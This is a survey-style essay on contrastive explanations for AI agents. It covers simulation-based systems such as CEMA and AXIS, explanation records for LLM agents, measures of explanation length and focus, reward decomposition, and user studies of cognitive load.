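Some puzzling behaviour shows up only across many actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to a tenth of all requests. Each of these choices may be unremarkable on its own, so an explanation needs to address how often the song is played.

They therefore define a behaviour as a function *m* that takes a policy and returns a number, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For tailgating, one could collect situations in which a car is close behind another and average the probability that it does anything other than slow down. A contrastive question becomes a difference between two probabilities, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it observes o:

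- Why overtake rather than stay in lane? *m* = π(overtake | o) − π(stay | o)
- Why overtake here but not there? *m* = π(overtake | here) − π(overtake | there)

If a car in a given situation overtakes with probability 0.7 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2, the first measure is 0.5. The second measure resembles Miller's bi-factual question because it compares the same action in two situations.

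This makes the question precise but doesn't answer it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain why *m* is high. One would identify the training experiences that raised it, another would measure how much each observed feature contributes to it, and the last would find the smallest change to the policy that would lower it to a chosen level. For a car that collides too often, that change might be to slow down instead of accelerating when another vehicle is close ahead. They have not implemented any of these, so nobody knows yet whether people would find the explanations helpful.

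One experiment trained a simulated car and measured a single behaviour, its tendency to take actions that cause collisions, in six chosen situations. The car first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly and keeping to the right. Later it learned to speed up, and crashed more. This happened because a crash deducted 1 point from the reward while high speed added up to 0.4 at every step, so the car gained more from the extra speed than it lost from the extra crashes.

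The choice of situations can distort such a measure. If someone defines overtaking as changing lanes 20 metres behind another car, a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres may appear to almost never overtake.

### Simulating other drivers

When several agents share a road, each reacts to the others, so a full explanation of one car's lane change would include everything nearby that influenced it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that uses simulation to select the causes worth mentioning. CEMA follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, according to which people imagine alternatives similar to what happened and choose as causes the things that tend to accompany the outcome across those alternatives.

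CEMA goes back to a moment before the car's action and simulates 100 ways in which events could have continued, with the other drivers' goals and routes varying according to how likely they are. The action occurs in some of these simulations and not in others. CEMA uses this in two ways. To find the purpose of the action, it compares the average rewards:

effect of the action = (average reward with the action) − (average reward without it)

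It does this separately for each part of the reward, such as travel time and avoiding collisions, and takes the part with the largest difference as the main purpose. To find what prompted the action, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the vehicles' behaviour whether the action will occur, and takes the features with the most weight as the causes.

In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, so the car changes lanes. If a passenger asks, "Why will you change lanes?", CEMA answers that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal and that the other vehicle will be slower. If the passenger asks, "Why aren't you going straight?", it answers that going straight would increase the time to the goal because the other vehicle is slowing down.

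Gyevnar and colleagues cite the consistency of these answers as a strength. It also shows that naming the foil changed very little. CEMA answers even a plain why-question by comparing simulations that contain the action with simulations that don't, so the implicit foil is whatever the car would probably have done otherwise. Besch and Gerstenberg's participants seemed to fill in an unstated foil in a similar way. When there is only one realistic alternative, the plain and contrastive answers will tend to be the same.

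The causes CEMA selected matched experts' explanations in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. They also matched when the first scenario had 20 vehicles and CEMA had to choose from 180 features, most of them irrelevant. A passenger would have little use for a full ranking of those features.

Gyevnar and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, five explanations came from CEMA and 25 were highly rated ones by other people. The human explanations scored 0.16 lower on average, not a significant difference. When CEMA's explanations were not identified as CEMA's, the gap was 0.22, a significant difference.

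People who had already read explanations also reported slightly more trust in autonomous vehicles (by 0.11) than people who had not. The explanations were a mix of human and CEMA ones, so CEMA alone can't account for the difference. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also reported more trust, but they may have rated them generously because they already trusted such vehicles. No group received a full account for comparison.

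### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA needs a model of how likely each future is. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) replaces CEMA's random sampling with a language model that selects which alternatives to try. The system, AXIS, first described in 2025, gives the model commands to add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a certain moment, or look up what one was doing. The model revises its explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds.

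For example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The model removes vehicle 1 and finds that vehicle 0 now stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. It then puts vehicle 1 back and tests the obvious foil, which the user never named, by making vehicle 0 keep to its lane. This is slower and less safe. Finally, the model checks vehicle 2 and concludes that it had no influence.

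Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. The comparison was with the same models explaining the scene without a simulator. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. It also used them to predict where the vehicle was going and what it would do next:

| Model (alone → with AXIS) | Correctness | Preference | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
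|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for every model and goal prediction improved for four, but next-action prediction got worse for three. With no explanation, Claude 3.5 predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53%, so giving some explanations was worse than giving none. Llama's gain in next-action prediction, for instance, was large partly because the earlier explanations had been misleading.

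The correctness and preference scores probably overstate how well AXIS performs. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation scored best on these same two measures, but a user could not tell which round that was. No people took part in the evaluation. Claude 3.5 scored the explanations and often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which most passengers would probably not miss. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people would like a shorter answer.

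AXIS also did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle from view. The models never simulated an irrational driver, apparently because they treated all drivers as sensible. A search for causes can't find a factor that its simulations never vary. Stronger models released since then might propose more alternatives.

### Agents that run on language models

In AXIS, the language model explains somebody else's driving. It can also be the agent. Such an agent works towards a goal by calling tools, for example a search engine or an airline's booking system, and deciding what to do next from what they return. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, and argue that an explanation has to cover the sequence, because a failure may start many steps before it shows. For an agent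 that books flights, they would include:

- the user's request;
- each step of the agent's written reasoning, and the action that followed;
- what the agent sent to each tool and what came back;
- any documents it retrieved, and changes to its plan or memory;
- evidence that the account is reliable, such as whether the run comes out the same when repeated.

Despite its name, the "Minimal Explanation Packet" is about as close to a full account as an outside observer can get. It still isn't a full causal account, because it records what the model read and did but not how the network got from one to the other.

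Chaduvula and colleagues used records like these to study why agents fail. Another language model, GPT-5, read the records of 50 airline tasks and marked various types of mistake without knowing which runs had succeeded. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of the failed runs, compared with 19% of the successful ones. This comparison is loosely contrastive, but it shows a correlation across many runs. Explaining a single failure requires finding the step in that run where the agent lost track.

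A contrastive question about a single step would be why the agent called one tool and not another. Chaduvula and colleagues say that answering it requires a record of the agent's options and state at that step, and that counterfactuals for such agents should cover alternative plans and tool calls, but they don't offer a method. One could in principle apply CEMA's approach by returning to the step, changing something and running the agent again. That would be harder than with a simulated car, since a language model may act differently each time it runs, and some tool calls, such as buying a ticket, are hard to undo.

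An agent's written reasoning often includes the alternatives it rejected, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that this reasoning may be persuasive without reflecting what drove the decision. They recommend checking it against the log and pointing out where the agent's actions differ from what it wrote.

When an agent's stated reason matches its action, a log can't show whether the reason led to the action. For example, a language-model coffee agent might look at Ann's calendar, write "Ann is out, so I'll order from the shop", and do so. To test whether her absence mattered, one could rerun the agent several times with a calendar that shows Ann at her desk. If it orders from the shop just as often, her absence made little difference, whatever the agent wrote. If it goes to her office instead, that is good evidence that her absence mattered.

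## How are the length and the focus of an explanation measured?

Contrastive explanations are supposed to help people partly because they are shorter than full ones, but how much shorter depends on what researchers count. An explanation can also be short without addressing the question, so researchers need to measure its focus as well as its length.

### Units of length

The unit of length usually depends on the form of the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, lists words or sentences for text, and depth, nodes or leaves for decision trees. It also mentions file size in bytes, which works for any explanation. *FunnyBirds* (2023), which tests explanations on artificial pictures of birds, gives a reason to distrust such automatic measures. A map highlighting the important parts of a picture takes up more memory than a complex formula, but people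 find the map much easier to understand.

Winikoff counts explanatory factors, which can give a different result from counting words. Two of the contrastive explanations from the 2026 study, both about a search-and-rescue drone, show the difference. In one, the drone moves towards a charging station "instead of charging the battery" because it is not at the station yet. In the other, it flies to a depot because it is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot. In Winikoff's wording, the depot explanation has two factors and 17 words, and the charging explanation has one factor and 16 words. The phrase that names the foil adds five words to the charging explanation but no factors.

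Factors can also be hard to count. In another scenario, the drone's reason is that it is with a first responder and holding the supplies, which could count as one factor or two. Lewis had the same difficulty with the bald tyre.

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) measured the length of people's explanations of 14 driving scenes in characters, tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), distinct words and sentences. Its results did not differ significantly between these units, probably because all of them increase as a text gets longer. Other participants judged how many causes each explanation mentioned. This count is closer to Winikoff's unit, but it depends on the reader. If an explanation says that a car stopped to obey the law and protect pedestrians, one reader might count two causes and another only one.

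Narayanan and colleagues measured decision trees by both depth and number of leaves. Their small trees had a depth of 3 and 4 or 5 leaves, and their large trees had a depth of 5 and 9 or 10 leaves. Depth limits how many tests a reader must follow to reach an answer, while the number of leaves affects how big the tree looks. A deeper tree can have fewer leaves, since a tree of depth 3 can have 8 leaves and a tree of depth 5 can have only 6.

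The length of a contrastive explanation can also be measured by counting the tests it contains. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for explaining why a program put something in one category (the fact) rather than another (the foil). The method trains a small decision tree to recognise the foil, then reports only the tests that separate the foil's branch from the fact's. On three tasks with 4, 9 and 13 features, the explanations averaged 1.33 tests.

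However, the method chooses the nearest branch that ends in the foil, so it always gives the shortest answer the tree allows. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that a more distant branch might be more accurate and cover more cases, but would need a longer explanation. For three of the four programs they tested on diabetes data, the average length was below one because the method sometimes found no difference and gave an empty answer.

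One of their examples also seems to be backwards. When asked why a flower is an iris Setosa and not a Versicolor, the system answers that a Versicolor's petals should be at most 0.8 cm wide, but Setosa is the species with such narrow petals. The explanation's length is two whether or not it is correct.

### Winikoff's random trees

Winikoff measured how much the contrastive filter shortens explanations, using four quantities:

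| Quantity | Meaning | The agent's own card rather than a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| F | Factors in the full account | 6 |
| C | Factors in the contrastive explanation | 2 |
| F − C | Saving | 4 |
| C/F | Proportion that remains | 0.33 |

To see whether such savings are typical, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, and every goal had two to five children. Choices alternated with groups of steps, and a node between the top and bottom levels was equally likely to be an action or a goal. Winikoff took these settings from a 22-node tree that Joost Broekens and colleagues used in 2010.

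For each action in a tree, the program generated a trace leading to it and determined which conditions held. It then calculated F, and calculated C for every valid foil.

When F was small, C could not be much smaller. Once F exceeded 10, the median value of C stayed roughly the same, so the median reduction grew with F. Winikoff also tried two example trees from the Intention Progression Competition, a lift controller and a logistics program. Contrastive explanations were substantially shorter for these too, though by varying amounts. Winikoff concludes that the method is scalable.

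### Why the contrastive answers stayed short

Much of this result follows from the definitions. The longest full accounts tend to be about actions late in a plan, because they include the preconditions of every earlier action. The contrastive filter removes all of those preconditions.

Late actions also tend to have only near foils, because an action in the middle of a plan is usually a possible first action only for a choice just above it. Distant foils, which make contrastive answers long, mostly belong to actions at the start of a plan, whose full accounts are short anyway. (There are exceptions when the agent can do the steps in any order.)

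The size of the random trees also limits C. With five alternating levels, an action has at most two choices above it, and each choice has at most four other options. By Winikoff's rules, this gives the following limits:

- If the foil branches off at the lower choice, C is at most 7. This is made up of four factors about the other options, one desire, one condition and the action's own precondition.
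- If the foil branches off at the top, C is at most 13.
- F can be as high as 37, because there can be 24 earlier actions, each with a precondition.

Other trees could give different results. If the coffee agent could choose freely between 30 sources of coffee, a contrastive answer about two of them would still include a factor for each of the 29 it did not choose. Deeper trees would also allow longer answers about distant foils. Winikoff notes that an earlier generator, by Yao and Wu, produces trees so regular that C is always the same for a given tree.

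The results also depend on which foils are included. The evaluation included every valid pair of fact and foil, but users may ask about some pairs much more often than others. The coffee tree has 12 pairs, because each of the four first actions (getting either card, going to the office and going to the shop) has the other three as foils. Only the two pairs that compare one card with the other have any saving. In the other ten, the foil branches off at the top of the tree and no action comes before the fact, so C equals F. The median saving for the coffee tree would therefore be zero, even though Winikoff's example has a saving of four.

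The evaluation also assumed that the user names a foil. The combined answers that the agent gives for unstated foils would save less.

### Focus

The length of an explanation does not determine its focus. "I wanted coffee" has only one factor, but that factor is irrelevant to the choice between the shop and Ann's office. The answer about the bee and the spider has five pairs, all of them relevant.

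Reviews of the field treat length and focus as separate properties. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) distinguishes compactness (the size of an explanation) from contrastivity (how well the explanation tells the event apart from other events). *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists size, contrastivity and relevance to the user's task separately.

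One could measure focus as the proportion of an explanation's factors that bear on the contrast. When the foil for getting the agent's own card is going to the shop, four of the six factors in Winikoff's answer are relevant, so the proportion is two thirds. But this measure requires someone to judge which factors are relevant, and Winikoff's evaluation only counts factors.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

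For agents that learn from rewards, researchers can choose the relevant factors by calculation. Designers often reward an agent for several things, and the agent can learn to predict each type of reward separately. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) use these predictions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

Let Q_c(s, a) be the future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The difference between two actions for this type of reward is then:

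Δ_c = Q_c(s, fact) − Q_c(s, foil)

A positive difference is a reason for the fact, and a negative one is a reason against it. The complete list of differences is a *reward difference explanation*. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only enough of them to show why the reasons for the fact outweigh the reasons against it.

Suppose a coffee robot has learned to go to the shop rather than the kitchen, and expects these differences (the numbers are invented):

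| Type of reward | Shop minus kitchen |
|---|---|
| Coffee quality | +6 |
| Food | +3 |
| Fresh air | +1 |
| Cost | −5 |
| Distance | −1.5 |
| Rain | −0.5 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages, which come to 7.
2. Take the advantages, largest first, until they exceed this total. Coffee quality alone is not enough, but quality and food come to 9.
3. Leave out the smaller of these two advantages, which reduces the total to 6.
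4. Take the disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed 6. Cost alone is not enough, but cost and distance come to 6.5.

The robot would therefore mention quality and food, which outweigh all the disadvantages, and cost and distance, which show why quality would not have been enough by itself. It would leave out the fresh air and the rain.

This method does not shorten the explanation if every reason is needed. If the fact is better in every respect, the minimal explanation is empty because there are no disadvantages to outweigh. An empty explanation therefore means that the choice was easy, whereas in van der Waa and colleagues' method it means that the system found no difference to report.

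Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, use a version that keeps only the advantages, so the coffee robot's explanation would have two reasons instead of four. Their example is an agent that collects fruit on a grid while trying to avoid lightning. It has nine types of reward, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. Explaining why the agent moved right rather than up takes three fruits, whose combined advantage of 0.22 outweighs disadvantages of 0.20. Explaining why it moved right rather than left takes only one fruit, whose advantage of 0.14 outweighs disadvantages of about 0.12. The length therefore depends on the foil, even when the fact is the same. Across all pairs of actions, one type of reward was enough in the vast majority of cases.

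*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formally defines the "minimally complete" explanations of Madumal, Miller and colleagues. These explanations are minimal in a different sense: they include causes according to their position in the causal chain, regardless of size.

The calculation identifies what mattered in the agent's decision, which may not be what people expect. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing site, its minimal explanation consisted mostly of rewards for its speed and its distance from the landing pad, which the task's designers had included to guide learning. A developer would want to know this, because one would expect the agent's decisions there to depend mainly on avoiding a crash.

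However, an explanation based on the agent's predictions can be minimal but misleading if those predictions are wrong. One of the tested learning algorithms produced predictions that did not match the agent's actual behaviour.

### Selecting steps and reasons

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, developed measures for choosing which steps of a robot's route to explain and what reasons to give. In their example, a robot at square 10 of a map can go east or south. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The expected distance to the destination is 5.555 from the square to the east, 9.999 from the square to the south, and 6.666 from square 10 itself. The two actions therefore have these values:

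- East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67
- South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

*Selectiveness* means explaining only critical squares, where the best and worst actions differ by more than a chosen threshold. Square 10 is critical because the difference there is 4 and the threshold is 0.

An action's *responsibility* is its value minus the lowest value available. It is 4 for south and 0 for east. The values are distances, so lower is better, and east is the better action.

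*Constrictiveness* measures how many options an action leaves open. Going east leaves four options at later critical squares and going south leaves two, so east is less constrictive, even though its score is higher.

The robot can therefore explain that it went east because this leads to the shortest and most flexible route. But the robot's reward in this example counts only distance, so flexibility, though an advantage of going east, was not a reason for the robot's choice.

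Chen and colleagues tested these measures on 100 people recruited online. Participants saw routes on three maps, each with seven kinds of explanation, and rated how well they understood each one and how far they trusted it to be correct. The simplest explanations just described the robot's moves. Others added a reason, listed only the critical moves, or did both. Participants also chose between explanations:

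| Choice | Preferred the selected or reasoned version | Preferred the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| One move with a responsibility reason, or the move alone | 46% | 38% |
| One move with a flexibility reason, or the move alone | 48% | 32% |
| Critical moves only, or every move | 26.3% | 57.7% |

People generally liked being given reasons and disliked having moves left out. Both kinds of reason also improved their ratings of understanding, and reasons based on responsibility increased trust. Listing only the critical moves lowered both ratings of understanding and trust, even though the explanation stated that the other decisions made no difference to the route.

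Chen and colleagues predicted that the combined version, which gave reasons only for the critical moves, would improve understanding, but it did not. They still conclude that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall. Their statistical tests treated the 2,100 ratings as independent, although each participant gave 21, so the differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

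Whether the combined version is longer than the plain list also depends on the unit of length. In the published example, the combined version covers four moves in 75 words, while the plain list covers seven moves in 49. Participants spent less time on the combined version, so word count was a poor guide in this case to how long people would take.

None of these explanations included a foil, and the plain versions had no reasons. The study therefore shows that people valued reasons for a robot's moves, but it did not compare contrastive explanations with full causal ones.

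### Stories about two plans

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) measured length in stored facts, or tuples. In its example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and the robot has to choose between bringing tea and cola. One tuple might be that the tea plan is cheaper than the cola plan. An older algorithm describes each plan separately, while the paper's new one leaves out the facts that the plans share and adds comparisons between them.

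They tried both algorithms on 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions, at three levels of detail. The average results for the lowest and highest levels were:

| Measure | Lowest detail (separate → contrastive) | Highest detail (separate → contrastive) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuples | 2.0 → 3.8 | 305.7 → 91.3 |
| Estimated listening time | 5 seconds → 9 seconds | 13 minutes → 4 minutes |
| Reading difficulty | 9.6 → 8.8 | 2.8 → 7.9 |

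The Dale–Chall score measures reading difficulty by estimating the school grade needed to understand a text. The estimate is based on sentence length and the proportion of words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar words.

At the highest level of detail, the contrastive stories had 70% fewer tuples but were harder to read. They joined facts with words like "while" and "which", whereas the separate stories used many short sentences. At the lowest level, the contrastive stories were longer, because the older algorithm included only the fact that both were plans.

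Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues calculated the listening times from word counts, at 160 words a minute. Nobody listened to the stories, so the times are not independent evidence of how quickly people could follow them. As the researchers acknowledge, four minutes is still too long for most conversations.

Leaving out shared facts also doesn't guarantee focus, because two plans can differ in ways that don't matter. Both drink plans include handing over the drink, but this is task 5 in the tea plan and task 7 in the cola plan, so it appears in the story as a difference. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest comparing only chosen qualities of the plans, such as cost. In the example, the algorithm then retrieves 7 tuples instead of 15. This makes the story more focused only if the listener cares about those qualities.

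### What the counts leave out

A count of factors doesn't account for what the listener already knows. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a pancake robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation has three factors: it wants to make pancake mix, it wants to make pancakes, and it has no mixer. The contrastive explanation has only the last. But participants had already read in the scenario description that the robot was making pancakes and had no mixer. From the contrastive explanation, they could learn only that the missing mixer was the reason for mixing by hand, which is not an extra factor.

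Factors also differ in how hard they are to understand. "A staff card is available" contains only simple words, but it would puzzle a visitor who doesn't know that the kitchen machine needs a card. A readability formula would not detect this. A valuing may take more thought than a belief because it relates two options, but it still counts as one factor.

These measures also leave out the effort of recalling the foil. In Narayanan's trees, "same as Alice" counts as one leaf, just as "up" does, but a reader who reaches it must then apply Alice's rule, which takes up to two more tests. A contrastive tree of depth 3 can therefore require five tests, as many as a complete tree that Narayanan and colleagues classed as large.

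## Does a shorter, contrastive explanation take less mental effort?

Researchers have to measure people's effort to learn which explanation is easier to take in, because counting leaves or factors cannot settle the question. The two experiments that come closest to testing whether contrastive explanations are easier did not find that they were, although neither is a perfect test.

### The argument from working memory

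People can hold only a little information in working memory while they think. Everything they read takes up some of that space, even if it is irrelevant to their question. A full explanation includes some irrelevant factors. A contrastive explanation leaves them out, so it should free up space for thinking about the factors that matter.

Winikoff predicted that contrastive explanations would impose less cognitive load because they are shorter, but the survey did not measure load. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) also expect contrastive explanations to be easier to parse because they are shorter. They add that these explanations directly address the gap in the listener's knowledge.

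The argument only works if the contrastive answer leaves a lot out, which it may not do when the foil is very different from what the agent did. The extra factors also have to be taxing to process. Six short facts about an errand probably aren't, especially for a reader who can skim, but thirty might be.

### Three kinds of load

Educational psychologists developed cognitive load theory to explain why some teaching materials are harder to learn from than others. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) applies its three kinds of load to explanations of automated decisions:

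- *Intrinsic load* comes from the difficulty of the information itself.
- *Extraneous load* comes from the way someone has presented the information, and a better presentation could reduce it.
- *Germane load* is the useful effort of fitting new information into what one already knows.

The irrelevant factors in a full explanation add extraneous load, because the listener has to sort them from the relevant ones. The foil in a contrastive explanation probably adds some intrinsic load, because the listener has to consider two cases. For example, to understand why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, they have to think about both ways of getting a card. Comparing the two may also teach them something about the agent, which would count as germane load. A contrastive explanation could therefore be better than a full one and take just as much effort.

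Most studies use a single rating of effort, which cannot separate the three kinds. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* used a separate question for each. For extraneous load, it asked people how hard it was to tell important information from unimportant, which is close to what contrastive explanations are meant to improve. For germane load, it asked how far each explanation had improved their understanding of the decision. This seems to measure the result of the effort more than the effort itself, since a clear explanation that took no effort would also score highly.

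### Ways of measuring load

The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) explains that people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, performance and frustration. In the original version, each person also weights the scales by how much each contributed to their workload. Researchers often skip the weighting and use the "raw" score.

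Only the mental demand scale comes close to measuring the load on working memory. A slow interface, for example, can raise people's frustration ratings without giving them anything more to think about. But the scales seem to distinguish between types of load. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people reported more mental demand after a complex conversation with a chatbot than after a simple one, while their ratings of physical demand did not differ significantly.

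A quicker option is to ask people how difficult the task was, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. They then rate the whole task, and the explanation may be a small part of it.

Response time is an imperfect measure of mental effort. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that people with explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 for people without them, and concludes that its explanations added no cognitive load. However, those times included watching a video, assembling an answer from lists and writing a short description, any of which could hide a difference in reading time. People can also think harder without taking longer.

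*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) does not use time as a measure of mental effort, partly because its timer kept running while participants entered their ratings. The effect of explanations on time differed greatly between its samples. Explanations raised the median time per page by a non-significant 6% in the main sample of 128 people, but by at least 80% in every scenario in another sample of 63.

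Psychologists also use secondary tasks to measure mental effort. A participant might press a key at every tone while reading an explanation, and slower reactions would suggest that the explanation was using more of their working memory. This method would be a good test of the argument for contrastive explanations because it measures how much capacity people have left. But the experiments on contrastive explanations have relied on ratings and response times.

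### Keeping Alice in mind

The maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues tested whether a smaller explanation offsets the effort of remembering the foil. Participants saw a map showing the agent's position, with a decision tree beside it, and chose the agent's next move from five options.

Each participant answered eight questions about eight different policies. Four came with complete trees and four with contrastive trees, and each set of four covered every combination of sizes. Before the contrastive questions, participants learned Alice's rule and had to answer five practice questions about it correctly. Halfway through, 98% passed a check that they still remembered the rule.

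Narayanan and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, so they used response time as their main measure and subtracted each person's own average. After the timer stopped, participants also rated the difficulty of the prediction from 1 to 5. The results were:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct answers (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
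| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. (For the two large trees, the text of the paper gives the p-value for response time as 0.0074, but its table gives 0.000074, which fits the reported t-value of −4.33. The difference is significant either way.)

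The third row matters most for the argument about length, because its contrastive tree had about half as many leaves as the complete one. People were still no faster with the contrastive tree and did not find it significantly easier. Where the two trees were the same size, people did better with the complete tree on one measure or the other. So a contrastive tree seems somewhat harder to use than a complete tree of the same size, and halving its size only made up for that difference.

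Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the contrastive trees may have done worse because people had to keep Alice's rule in mind, but say that their results do not show exactly why. They chose the questions so that half of the contrastive trees led to "same as Alice" and half led directly to a move. If applying her rule slowed people down, the first half should have taken longer. A test of "contrast reference impact", presumably this comparison, found no significant difference (p = 0.60), which counts against the simplest version of their idea. Perhaps remembering the rule takes effort even when the answer doesn't depend on it, or perhaps a tree with two types of leaf is just harder to read.

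The trees also had to fit on a screen. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive trees might do better when compared with much larger complete trees, which people would struggle to use at all. The results come from 51 of the 87 people recruited. The other 36 failed the practice questions twice, so those who remained were presumably fairly comfortable with decision trees.

### Is a memorised rule like a real expectation?

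Someone who asks why the coffee agent went to the shop rather than to Ann's office already has the office in mind, so they don't need to memorise anything. Alice's rule, by contrast, was arbitrary, and participants had only just learned it. They also had no reason to expect the agent to behave as she did.

The maze participants also had a different task from someone who asks a why-question. They had to work out what Alice would do before they could turn "same as Alice" into a prediction. The person asking about the shop already knows what the agent did and what it didn't do, so they have nothing to work out when they hear "Ann was out". For both reasons, the experiment probably overstates how much effort it takes to understand a contrastive answer to an ordinary question about a single action.

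It may be a fairer test of explanations that describe an agent's whole policy. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the familiar policy could be whatever the user would have done without the agent. A doctor who knows the standard guidelines well might understand "same as the guidelines, except for patients over 80" with little effort. A new user would be in much the same position as the participants learning about Alice.

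The experiment may also be relevant when an agent has to guess the foil. Miller notes that this may be necessary because getting the foil from the listener may be difficult or even infeasible. If the agent guesses wrongly, the listener first has to take in an alternative they had never considered. Winikoff's combined answer for an unstated foil avoids this risk, but it is often as long as the full account.

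What people use the explanation for also matters. Narayanan and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir in which people had to choose the better of two agents. An explanation that contrasted the agents' policies helped them choose more effectively than two complete summaries did. They needed to know how the policies differed, whereas the maze participants needed to know what the agent would do.

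### One reason or three

Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on 628 people, who had to choose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. One of these is Natalie, who is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes group activities indoors. The AI recommends pilates. Participants saw one of two main types of explanation:

- A "unilateral" explanation gives every reason for the recommendation. Pilates suits Natalie's fitness, her goals and her preferences.
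- A contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which a model of human choices predicted that many people would pick. The only reason it gives is flexibility.

A unilateral explanation is close to a full account because it gives every reason for the AI's choice, including reasons that also apply to the alternative. Other participants received a contrast with a random exercise, a contrast with the exercise they had just chosen, or no help from the AI.

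Rated mental demand did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that the explanations took equal effort, because Buçinca and colleagues measured mental demand by having participants rate one statement at the end, "I found this task mentally demanding." That rating covered 24 decisions, ten of which everybody made without help. The rating did not change significantly even when participants had no AI, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference between two explanations.

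The contrastive explanations were not necessarily shorter, either. In Natalie's case, both explanations are about 70 words long. The contrastive one has a single reason, but it also needs a sentence for the concession that resistance training is better for building muscle and another for how the two exercises differ. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving people fewer reasons, but not the effect of giving them less to read.

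People learned more from contrastive explanations. On five further questions without help, those who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen unilateral ones, after adjusting for how well people did beforehand. One possible reason, based on cognitive load theory, is that people spent less effort sorting through reasons and more on understanding the difference between the exercises. A single overall rating of mental demand cannot confirm this, and the rating was not correlated with how much people learned.

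### Hiding the irrelevant parts

The argument from working memory should also apply to other ways of removing irrelevant material. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested one of these with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI highlighted the words that had influenced it most, which could include words like "this" and "to". The selective version greyed out the highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant. This version had no foil, so it tests whether removing irrelevant material helps when people don't have to spend mental effort on a contrast.

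In the first study, some of the 118 participants taught the system what they considered relevant by going through ten reviews and either writing down important words or criticising the AI's highlights. They then judged 20 more reviews with its help. They rated the task as more mentally demanding than did a control group that saw all the highlights and had nothing to teach. Lai and colleagues think this was because teaching the system took extra work.

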